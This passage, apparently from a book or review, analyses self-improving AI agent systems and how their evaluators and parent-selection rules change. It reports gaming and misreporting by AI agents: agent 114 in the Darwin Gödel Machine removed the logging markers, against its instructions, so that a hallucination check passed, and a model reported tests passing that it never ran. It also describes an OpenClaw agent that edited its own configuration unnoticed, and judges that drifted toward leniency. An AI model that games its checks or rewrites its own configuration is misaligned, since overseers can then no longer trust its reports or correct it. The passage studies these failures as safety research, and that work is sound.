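The archive keeps every agent that works, so the system decides what to pursue mainly by picking parents. The rule for picking them is therefore the closest thing here to an interestingness criterion. In the main experiments it is a formula that people wrote. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\mathrm{mid}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

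where αᵢ is the agent's test score, α_mid is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and nᵢ is the number of working children the agent already has. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet developed much.

In a separate experiment, the agents could rewrite this rule. The system began by picking parents at random, and then the code of the most recently added agent made the choice in each round. *Hyperagents* compares this with random choice throughout and with the hand-written formula, using five runs of each. Each score is an average over the paper and robot jobs, on tasks the agents had not seen. The first agent scored 0.030.

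| How the system picked parents | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| By rules that the agents edited | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| By the hand-written formula | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

Five runs are too few to tell whether the agents' edits helped, or whether people still write better rules. The agents' own rules scored about three-fifths of the way from random choice to the hand-written formula, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the interval for the hand-written formula includes both other scores.

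The rules themselves are more informative. Within the first few rounds of every run, the agents had written a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method for dividing effort between options that look good and options that nobody has tried much. It gives each agent the score

$$u_i = \hat{\alpha}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where α̂ᵢ is the test score on a common scale, N is the total number of children and c is the weight on exploration. The table applies both formulas to an invented archive of four agents, with the best test score rescaled to 1 and the worst to 0.

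| Agent | Test score | Children | Chance under the hand-written formula | Upper confidence bound, c = 1 | Upper confidence bound, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 18% | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 39% | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 7% | 1.39 | 0.70 |

When c is 1, the agents' formula ranks C first, and C is also the most likely choice under the hand-written formula. Halving c to 0.5 makes the agents' formula rank A first.

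Later versions were more elaborate. Some turned the scores into probabilities, using a "temperature" that set how random the choice was and changed with the size of the archive or the rate of recent progress. A typical late rule added bonuses for exploration, diversity and recency to the test score, then multiplied the total by a bonus for elite agents. Several runs also produced rules that detected stagnation. One raised the weight on exploration by 40% if the scores hardly varied. The paper suggests that this complexity kept the agents' rules from beating the simple formula, since they had many settings and were sensitive to them.

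*Hyperagents* interprets the early appearance of the upper confidence bound as a sign that the meta agent recognised a broadly useful principle. But the agents might have written the formula whatever had happened in their archives, because it dates from 2002 and a language model has almost certainly encountered it many times in training. If so, the fixed language model influenced the new criterion more than anything the system had discovered did. One could test this by giving the meta agent a misleading archive, in which agents with many children kept producing the best new ones, and seeing whether it still wrote the same formula.

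The set-up also allowed self-serving revision. Suppose an agent wrote a rule that always picks the newest agent. It would pick itself, its child would inherit the rule and do the same, and no other agent in the archive would be picked again, however good it was. *Hyperagents* reports no such rule. But a recency bonus has a weaker version of the same effect, because it favors the newest agent, whose code applies the bonus. The bonus may still have been sensible, since the search has had little time to develop recent agents. Always picking the newest agent would probably have lowered scores. In a control experiment without an archive, where each agent replaced the last, the median score was 0 on papers and 0.116 on robots, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system.

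### Why the tests stayed fixed

The agents' rules all used test scores from the fixed evaluator as an input. An agent could decide how to weigh a high score against a large number of children, but not what earned a high score. Someone who knew the tests could predict that successful agents would come to agree with the conference's decisions, whichever rule picked the parents. Judged by what predicts the outcome, the tests contain the system's main objective, and the parent rule affects how the search reaches it. The experiment also needed fixed tests, because nobody could have compared the scores of 0.491 and 0.532 if each agent had written its own tests.

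In the paper-reviewing task, where the agents were themselves judges, the fixed test also exposed a reviewer that had become too lenient. One edit had added phrases such as "critical yet fair" to the reviewer's prompt. The new version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The meta agent could see the problem because it had the conference's real decisions to compare with. It blamed the wording and wrote explicit grounds for rejection. Without those decisions, a rise in acceptances might have looked like a rise in the quality of the papers.

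This kind of anchor also has faults. Conferences sometimes reject good papers and accept bad ones, and *Hyperagents* warns that agents will learn whatever biases the acceptance decisions contain and may make them worse.

The paper keeps evaluation fixed for stability and safety, to make runs comparable and to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. It acknowledges that this limits how far the system can modify itself. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which the paper suggests may be due to the fixed tasks and scores. It proposes letting tasks, evaluators and search strategy develop together. That explanation may be right, but the language model was also fixed and could equally have limited the agents.

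Limited computing power is another reason to leave the search procedure alone, and it is why Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Testing a new tool takes one round of problems, but testing a new way of picking parents means running the search long enough to see how their descendants perform. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang's team expected that evolving the search procedure as well might require exponentially more computing to reach the same results.

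A more recent system makes the search procedure editable and spreads the work of revising it over a single run. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite how it picks parents, which discoveries it keeps, its memory, its internal tests and its procedure for revising all of these. The agent decides how many attempts to make before its next review and doesn't change its own code until then. At the review, it examines the results and can make changes or undo earlier ones. On ten problems in algorithm design, it scored 20.5% higher on average than EvoX, another system that evolves its rule for picking parents. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much any one of the agent's abilities contributed.

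Organon also keeps the official score and the total number of attempts fixed. The agent can invent tests to help it decide what to try next, but the official score determines which solution it finally returns. This seems sensible, because a misleading internal test wastes some attempts but can't make a bad solution count as good.

### The agent that removed its markers

Keeping the evaluator out of the agents' reach does not always protect the score. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its own agents. Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input grew very long. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them. Such reports then became part of the agent's input, so it went on to act as if its code had passed,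 according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's company account of the project.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that was only imitating a tool call would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking function could find them. Each agent attempted three problems. On each, it could earn up to 1 point for showing no sign of invented tool use and, only if it showed none, up to 1 more for using tools in all of its calls to the model. The final score was the average over the three problems, with a maximum of 2.

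The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, by honest means. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the program could tell more reliably whether a tool had run, and had then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications to the original program. It had removed the markers, against its instructions. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, so the checking function found nothing even though the fault remained.

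This was self-serving revision without any change to the evaluator. The researchers had even hidden the checking function from the agents, because they found that cheating was more common when agents could read it. But the function relied on markers that the agents' own code produced, so agent 114 was able to improve its record without improving its work, as EURISKO's rule H59 had done by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

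It is hard to say whether the agent had anything like an intention to cheat. Comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which is how a programmer might describe ordinary tidying. Selection would have favoured the change either way, because agents with high scores are more likely to be picked as parents.

Rescoring old agents would not have exposed the problem, because the evaluator had not changed. Sakana AI credits the archive with revealing it, because the archive preserved every modification and people could look up how agent 114 had earned its score. This worked for one suspiciously good agent with a two-step history, but it would be much harder with thousands of agents whose code had grown too complicated to follow.

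The researchers could have prevented this trick by having a program outside the agents' control write the markers. In the main hyperagent experiments, the evaluator depends less on what the agents report, because it compares their predictions with a conference's decisions or measures how well a robot moves. An agent can't improve those results by rewriting its logs. It could still find answers that exploit a weakness in the test, which is why *Hyperagents* reserves a separate set of tasks for the final scores.

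Agents have also misbehaved during evaluations outside such small experiments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved models OpenAI was evaluating.

### Creativity and control

The marker episode is a strong reason to deny agents access to whatever judges them. But researchers who study the safety of open-ended systems disagree about how much control is desirable, or even possible.

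Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what a designer hopes for from what a search selects, and add that the resulting agents may want something different from both. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people pursue food and sex for their own sake, and many use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is good about human life comes from this gap. People can ask whether their desires are worth having, and they have built institutions that serve other ends. It might therefore be good for agents in an open-ended search to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Most AI safety research instead tries to keep an agent's goals close to the intended ones.

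People approve of human values partly because they judge by those same values, which weakens the analogy's appeal. By the standard of reproductive success, birth control would presumably count as a failure, much as the missing markers did for Zhang and colleagues. Humans are also a single case, so nobody knows how often agents that outgrow their incentives end up with better ones.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know either. In their examples, people's attempts to steer evolution had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest left it alone and caused great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. The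 hyperagents offer a rough version of this test, since all five runs that could edit the parent rule started from the same agent. The runs were predictable in that all five arrived at the upper confidence bound, but they did not consistently arrive at a strong rule.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are more worried. In an earlier version, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, they called for work on the risks so that deployment would be safe. In the revised version, they say that researchers must address the risks before further development, although they also say they do not want to restrict development broadly.

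Their central argument starts from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, in which an open-ended system always goes on to produce something that an observer with today's knowledge would find harder to predict. Approving the system today therefore gives limited assurance about what it will do later. In symbols, let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from a product A, and let ε be the most harm anyone will accept. Approval fails if

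$$\exists\, t<t'<t^{*}:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^{*}})>\varepsilon$$

The system may make something acceptable next month and something unacceptable the month after. The reviewer that suddenly accepted 94% of papers is a mild example, since anyone who had approved it two versions earlier would have learned little about the later version. Sheth and colleagues cite a more worrying report about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behaviour had drifted.

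A system that meets the definition is unpredictable, but not necessarily harmful. Visitors to Picbreeder could not predict the next picture, but the pictures were harmless. How much unpredictability matters depends on what a system can do, and Sheth and colleagues accept this when they allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine. Hyperagents also seem unlikely to meet the definition for long, since they stopped improving within a few hundred rounds on a fixed set of tasks.

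Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that safety can lag behind rapid growth, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and there is no obvious reason this would make the agents' ideas less novel. The trilemma is more plausible for a system that already has all the easy precautions, when the next might be having a person read every change.

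Some researchers doubt that such measures are needed, because groups of agents may learn to cooperate on their own. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, loosely constrained one. Others think that constraining open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes them useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that finding risks early may prevent both harmful failures and hasty regulation. They agree with a third group that open-ended search can make AI safer, for instance by finding inputs that cause a model to misbehave, but they think its risks still need study.

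The main disagreement about remedies is whether the part that checks the system should itself be able to change. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Sheth and colleagues expect fixed constraints to become outdated as a system finds new kinds of things to do, so they propose overseers that develop alongside it and might even be open-ended themselves. But such an overseer needs its own revision rule, and somebody has to decide what counts as better oversight.

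The two proposals are easier to combine than they look. In the marker experiment, the record of which tools had run needed to be out of the agents' reach, but the function that interpreted it could change. If agents had imitated tool calls without copying the markers, the researchers would have wanted to change the function, and a trustworthy record would have let them apply the new one to every agent in the archive.

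## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets agents rewrite the judges that score them, but a new judge takes over only if it agrees better than the current one does with a record of decisions people have already made, which the agents can't alter. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that a species must keep adapting because the species around it do too.

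When Iacob and colleagues apply the system to scientific papers, it tests its reviewers against conferences' accept-or-reject decisions, which exist for thousands of old papers. The best reviewer then scores the new papers that the system's writers produce.

### How a reviewer gains and loses its place

Each entry in the archive is a workspace, which holds a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that edits all three. In the first workspace, the writer and the reviewer are each a single call to a language model with a short prompt. The search then repeats these steps:

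1. Appoint a reviewer. The official reviewer scores every writer in the archive, and its code stays the same until the next checkpoint.
2. Search. At each step, the program either has a meta agent edit a promising workspace or tests an existing one. Writers submit new papers to the official reviewer. The reviewers in the workspaces, who are the challengers for its place, judge old papers.
3. Compare the challengers. At the checkpoint, the program makes a cautious estimate of each candidate's accuracy on the old papers and appoints the one with the highest estimate. The official reviewer wins ties.
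4. Erase outdated scores. If the reviewer has changed, the program deletes every score that depended on the old one. The writers stay in the archive, but the new reviewer has to judge them afresh.

An epoch is the period between consecutive changes of reviewer. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many tests as the one before, and a full run has 12,288 tests.

The cautious estimate for a reviewer e is

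$$b(e) = I^{-1}_{0.05}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

where S and F are the numbers of old papers it judged correctly and incorrectly, and I⁻¹ gives the 5th percentile of a beta distribution. In other words, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer's real accuracy is higher than b, if all accuracies seemed equally likely beforehand. A challenger that has judged five papers and got them all right has an estimate of 0.61. A reviewer that has been right about 80 papers out of 100 has an estimate of 0.73, so it keeps its place.

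Erasing old scores matters because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable. If a lenient reviewer accepts 9 of one writer's 10 papers and its stricter replacement accepts 5 of another's 10, the scores don't show which writer is better. When Iacob and colleagues left old scores in place, changing the reviewer hardly altered the agents' ranking, and replacements eventually stopped.

### What the agents cannot edit

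The meta agent can change anything in its workspace, including its own instructions and time limits. It can't change the decisions on the old papers, the replacement rule or the scoring harness (the program that runs the tests and records the results). The language model and the total budget also stay the same. The system shows the meta agent results only from a separate training set, to keep it from tailoring a reviewer to the papers that decide promotions.

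The old decisions are the anchor, and they contain most of the system's objective, because someone who had read them could predict that reviewers would come to agree with the conference without knowing how any reviewer worked. They could predict much less from the replacement rule alone, since it favours neither strictness nor leniency. In a run on programming exercises, the system replaced its code reviewer three times, and each new reviewer had narrower grounds for failing code. One evolved prompt advised the reviewer to prefer a pass if the evidence was balanced. The same rule could have favoured stricter reviewers if the people whose decisions formed the anchor had been stricter.

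Iacob and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of this dependence. A noisy or biased anchor can let the evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to the standard it already contains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a faulty anchor in another system. A bug had inverted a label, so an agent appeared wrong when it correctly pointed out missing tax clauses. The program improving the agent then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's measured performance rose, although it had become worse at its job.

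### How much a replacement can lose

Even with a perfect anchor, the program could replace a reviewer with a less accurate one, because it has only estimates of the candidates' accuracy. Let Q(e) be the actual accuracy of reviewer e on the old papers. If the program could measure Q exactly, each new reviewer would get at least one more paper right than the last, so 100 papers would allow at most 100 replacements.

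Suppose instead that no estimate is wrong by more than η. The program appoints a new reviewer only if b(new) is higher than b(old), so

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new})-\eta \ge b(\text{old})-\eta \ge Q(\text{old})-2\eta$$

If η is 0.02, one replacement can lower the reviewer's accuracy by at most 0.04. A loss close to that limit happens when the program underestimates the old reviewer's accuracy and overestimates the new one's. For example, the old reviewer might have an accuracy of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.78, while a challenger has an accuracy of 0.762 and an estimate of 0.782. The challenger would then replace the old reviewer despite being 0.038 less accurate.

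The bound covers a single replacement. The possible loss over ten depends on whether the program keeps its original estimates or makes new ones at every checkpoint. If it makes new ones, it might overrate a reviewer when appointing it, then underrate it at the next checkpoint and replace it with a worse one. Ten such replacements could lower accuracy by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40. If the program instead keeps each reviewer's original estimate, every new reviewer must have a higher estimate than all the earlier ones. Only the errors in the first and last estimates then matter, so the total loss is at most 0.04, however many replacements there are.

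The Red Queen Gödel Machine is somewhere in between, because it adds new results to each reviewer's record without discarding the old ones. Its estimates can change, but they should become more accurate. An η of 0.02 is optimistic for a reviewer that has judged 100 papers, since the cautious estimate of 0.73 for 80 correct verdicts is already 0.07 too low. Much of this underestimate cancels out when comparing candidates that have judged similar numbers of papers.

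A more serious limitation is that Q measures accuracy only on the anchor. A reviewer can get better at judging old papers without getting better at judging what the system's own agents produce.

### A coder and its lenient reviewers

This is roughly what happened on DeepSWE, a collection of 113 long software tasks. The tasks come with executable tests, so the system didn't need a learned evaluator to tell whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) worked. Iacob and colleagues added one anyway to see whether a second assessment would help the search. They compared the result with a baseline that searches over hyperagents using a fixed evaluator.

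Using GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the baseline's coder and 68.8% for the model in a standard harness. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the Red Queen coder led the baseline's coder by 23 tasks to 21 at low effort, and by 24 to 23 at high effort. On the separate set of 166 programming exercises, the Red Queen coder solved 119 and the baseline's coder 116.

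The reviewers' scores probably did not produce even this small lead on DeepSWE. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times. The replacement rule is meant to raise the official reviewer's score on the anchor, a set of patches known to be good or bad, and over the first three replacements that score rose from 0.03 to 0.22. But these reviewers accepted nearly all the patches from the system's own coders. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of those that failed the tests.

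The last reviewer accepted 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of working ones. The search had already produced its winning coder by then, after the third replacement, when the run had used about a fifth of its tokens. The reviewers' scores can have done little to guide the search towards it. But the edits that led to the winning coder included improvements to the reviewer and changes to how the coder used reviews when revising its patches, so the system may have learned something useful about coding from working on reviewing. The difference was two tasks, so it could also have been luck.

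### Papers and proofs, judge by judge

Paper writing has no executable tests, so the evaluation is less certain. Each writer produced 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. A panel of four automated reviewers judged them: one from Sakana AI, one from *Hyperagents*, the baseline's own and the Red Queen system's own. The table gives the percentage of papers that each reviewer accepted. The last row covers 100 papers written by people, half of which the conference had accepted.

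| Papers by | Sakana AI | *Hyperagents* | Baseline | Red Queen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline writer | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen writer, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen writer, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |
| People | 13 | 25 | 45 | 32 | 28.8 |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much searching as the baseline writer, but a similar amount of searching was enough for most of the improvement. Without the system's own reviewer, the lead is about as large, with averages of 25.7% for the baseline writer and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer.

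It is unclear whether the papers were good. The four reviewers disagreed about the same papers, accepting from 5% to 86% of those by the best writer. On average, they accepted its papers more often than papers by people. It seems more likely that the panel overrates AI writing than that a program working from titles and abstracts wrote better papers than people did. The writers and reviewers all used the same language model, GPT-5.5, and no person judged the new papers.

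Replacing the reviewer kept the search from stalling. In a separate test with a reviewer that never changed, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the writer's score could not improve further. That reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 78%, compared with 91% or more in the runs that allowed replacements.

For proof writing, the anchor was a set of human grades for solutions to Olympiad problems. Iacob and colleagues compared the resulting provers with IMO25, a human-designed system for such problems. The table shows the percentage of 20 problems for which each grader gave full marks. ProofAutoGrader is an existing automated grader.

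| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | Baseline's grader | Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Baseline | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Red Queen, best found | 40 | 45 | 60 |

The best Red Queen prover had the highest average score, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for IMO25 and 3.73 for the baseline. These averages have standard errors of about 0.4, and the lead over IMO25 came entirely from the system's own grader. The other two graders' scores averaged 4.03 for the Red Queen prover and 4.08 for IMO25. The Red Queen prover also wrote fewer perfect proofs than IMO25, but more that were nearly complete.

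The Red Queen grader gave full marks to 12 of its partner's proofs, whereas the other graders gave them to 8 and 9. It may have been right, since it matched human grades on held-out proofs better than the others did. But other provers wrote those proofs, so the test doesn't show how well it judges its partner's work. A single edit to the shared workspace introduced both the grader's first detailed rubric and the prover's first detailed prompt, so the two agents may share blind spots. This isn't clearly self-serving revision, since a grader's promotion didn't depend on giving its partner high marks, but shared blind spots could raise the prover's score in much the same way.

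### Rejecting what earlier reviewers accepted

For papers, Iacob and colleagues did try to correct a bias of this kind. The baseline's reviewer was the most accurate of the four on human-written papers, matching the conference's decisions 88% of the time. It accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of AI-written ones. The anchor contained no AI-written papers, so adding more human-written papers to it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

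They therefore added a second source of examples, the adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI papers it accepted go into the pool, and the next reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r$$

where p₊ is the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of the conference's rejected papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects.

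The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the system's reviewer before the change. The conference had accepted half of the 100 human papers in the test. The earlier reviewer accepted 38 of those 50 papers and 4 of the other 50, while the new one accepted 31 and 1. Judged by the conference's decisions, the new reviewer wrongly accepted three fewer human papers but wrongly rejected seven more.

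The formula shows why the new reviewer could still win. On these test results, the first two terms give the earlier reviewer 0.61 and the new one 0.555. If the earlier reviewer still accepted every paper in the pool, the new one would overtake it by rejecting just over 22% of them.

The pool also weakens the guarantee about replacements. Its contents change whenever a reviewer loses its place, which can shift any reviewer's score by up to 0.25 even if that reviewer hasn't changed. The bound has to allow for this shift as well as for errors in the estimates.

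Iacob and colleagues chose to give AI papers special treatment and set the weight of that goal at a quarter. The agents could change neither. The formula counts accepting any paper in the pool as a mistake, even if the paper deserved acceptance, so a reviewer would earn the most credit by rejecting the whole pool. Equal treatment was not the target, and this search happened to stop at similar acceptance rates.

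Equal rates would be a questionable target anyway. A writer that starts from a title and an abstract has probably run no experiments, so a fair reviewer might reject nearly all of its papers. The adversarial pool may still be a sensible correction, but people added this objective when they disliked what the evaluator had learned. The system could revise its reviewers any number of times without arriving at it by itself.

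### Graders with fewer labels

The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs many human decisions. Two other systems from 2026 also revise their evaluators but need far fewer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, build a metric from small detectors, each for a particular kind of fault. An evolutionary search tries combinations of them and favours those that agree with a reference set of only ten items. It also takes account of consensus about unlabelled outputs. A second reference set is kept out of the search as an audit.

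Zhang and colleagues then used the metric to improve agents' skills in writing code, querying databases and writing reports. The agents improved 88% to 110% as much as they would have with the correct answers or the best available rubric. For instance, if correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, the evolved metric would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. When they removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric became a "vacuous detector", which presumably means it no longer distinguished good work from bad.

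Ten items were not enough to prevent cheating in report writing. The evolved skills came to exploit the rubric, which a separate judge detected. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and a judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs it decided. As with the adversarial pool, the correction depended on a judgement from outside the evolving metric.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) relies even less on labels. It revises the prompts of a solver, which does the tasks, and a grader, which scores and criticises the results. It changes the grader in odd-numbered rounds and the solver in even-numbered ones, which makes it easier to tell which change made a difference. An updater, also a language-model agent, proposes each revision without correct answers or human grades. The system uses a labelled set of 3 to 20 tasks only to decide which versions to keep and when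 to stop. A variant that ran for a fixed number of rounds without this set did about as well.

DUET's main check is that the updater can inspect the work directly. If the grader praises a spreadsheet with a wrong total, the updater can open the file and find the error. But inspecting the file can't establish whether a financial analysis is deep enough. For that judgment, DUET relies on the updater's language model and on instructions that people wrote, and DUET can't change either. The instructions tell the updater to treat the grader's report as "evidence, not ground truth" and to avoid rules that fit only one task.

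The table compares the agents before and after revision. The solver's figures come from each benchmark's own evaluator. The grader's figures show how often it preferred the better of two outputs, with half credit for ties.

| Tasks | Solver before | Solver after | Grader before | Grader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 96.5 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
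| Professional documents | 47.6 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet edits | 72.6 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The solver improved on all four benchmarks, but the grader improved clearly on only two. For those two, Gao and colleagues had chosen pairs in which the worse output looked better, so the grader had apparently become less likely to be misled by appearances. In the financial pairs, for example, the worse answer always had more citations.

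However, the solver can improve even when the grader doesn't, so the grader has to be checked against an outside measure. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have recently changed. When it took the financial tasks in a fixed order instead, the grader's agreement fell to 62.7%, below its starting point, while the solver still reached 95.9%. In another test, the initial prompts told the grader to be biased and the solver to speculate. The solver recovered from 91.1% to 95.8%, but the grader improved only from 68.0% to 68.8%.

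*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the Red Queen Gödel Machine's labels contribute. It tests a version that replaces the labels with whatever the agents can observe while doing a task. This version completed 33.7% of a set of office workflows, compared with 31.8% for a similar but simpler search that evolved only the agents doing the tasks. On banking tasks, both completed 41.2%. When the simpler search could use the benchmark's own scores, it completed 42.6% of the office workflows and 56.4% of the banking tasks. Those scores came from the same tasks it was attempting, which is more help than an anchor normally gives. Even so, changing the evaluator made little difference without labels, and a reliable score helped much more.

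## Models and agents that judge themselves without an outside score

In their comparison, Lin and colleagues removed the labels from a system that normally uses them. Other systems are designed to work without an outside score, usually because none exists for their task. Ren and colleagues think modern agents still need a reliable way to evaluate themselves, which EURISKO lacked.

### A model that marks its own answers

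Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model, Llama 2 70B, both answer requests and mark the answers. They first trained it on 3,200 answers by people and 1,630 examples of marking. A model had produced the example marks, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new requests.
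2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. It marks each answer out of five, three times, and the program averages the marks. A fixed rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The program pairs the best answer to each request with the worst, and drops ties.
5. Training on these pairs makes answers like the winners more likely.

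The updated model does both jobs in the next round, so its standard for a good answer can change with every update. The rubric's wording, the source of the requests and the training method stay the same.

With GPT-4 as referee, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.94% of the time before any self-marking and 20.44% after two rounds of it. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its rankings of pairs of answers matched people's 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% afterwards. But the marking examples had already raised this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%, more than four times the gain from self-marking. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Before adding the marking examples, Yuan and colleagues tried a different five-point prompt, and the model agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% under the prompt they kept. Most of the model's skill as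 a judge therefore came from the marking examples and the rubric, which it couldn't change.

Over the same two rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so length may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the later models also did better when Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them. However, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding had done poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge a solution one step at a time.

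### Marking the marks

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) thought that progress would soon stall if training improved a model's answers but not its judging. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they gave a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a third role as meta-judge. The model writes seven answers to each request and marks each one 11 times. For the answer whose marks vary most, the meta-judge compares the judgements in pairs and decides which follows the rubric better. They then train the model on the best and worst judgements, along with the best and worst answers, to improve both its judging and its answering.

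They also tried to stop the answers from growing. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest marks for a request, any answer that scores at least

$$S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

counts as a top answer, and the shortest top answer wins. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and the marks run from 3.8 to 4.8. The threshold is then 4.4, so a short answer with 4.5 beats a long one with 4.8.

After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the test that corrects for response length. Self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. As in the earlier design, the model had first learned to grade responses from examples based on human rankings.

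The meta-judge became more biased in two ways. When two judgements gave different marks, it preferred the judgement with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the marks were equal, it chose whichever judgement came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Wu and colleagues trained the judging only in the first two rounds, and say that the position bias prevented further improvement in the third.

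They also had successive judges mark answers from the original model, the check recommended earlier for detecting a changed judge. The average mark rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, although the answers were no better.

This inflation had little effect on which answers training rewarded, because training depends on how answers to the same request compare. If every mark rises by half a point, the same answers win and lose. But a lenient judgement nearly always beat a strict one, so training rewarded leniency whether or not it was accurate. This is self-serving revision in the judging, though an odd case because one model played every role. The growing preference for whichever judgement came first looks more like drift, since it favoured no particular kind of judgement.

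Neither bias shows that the answers got worse, and the success rate kept rising in the last two rounds. But scores clustered near five make it harder to tell a good answer from a better one, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. A later paper, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), includes a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the answers' length and order.

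### When a changing judge does harm

Self-rewarding can also make a model's answers worse. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested it on four models and used GPT-5 to rate the answers to a set of safety questions. Llama-3.2-3B was the weakest judge, and its marks agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding lowered its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%, while the three stronger models held steady or improved.

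To test whether bad marks were the cause, they reversed some of the correct marks of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the stronger models. Its answer quality started at 89.9%.

| Marks that agreed with GPT-5 at the start | Change in answer quality after three rounds, in points |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no marks reversed) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

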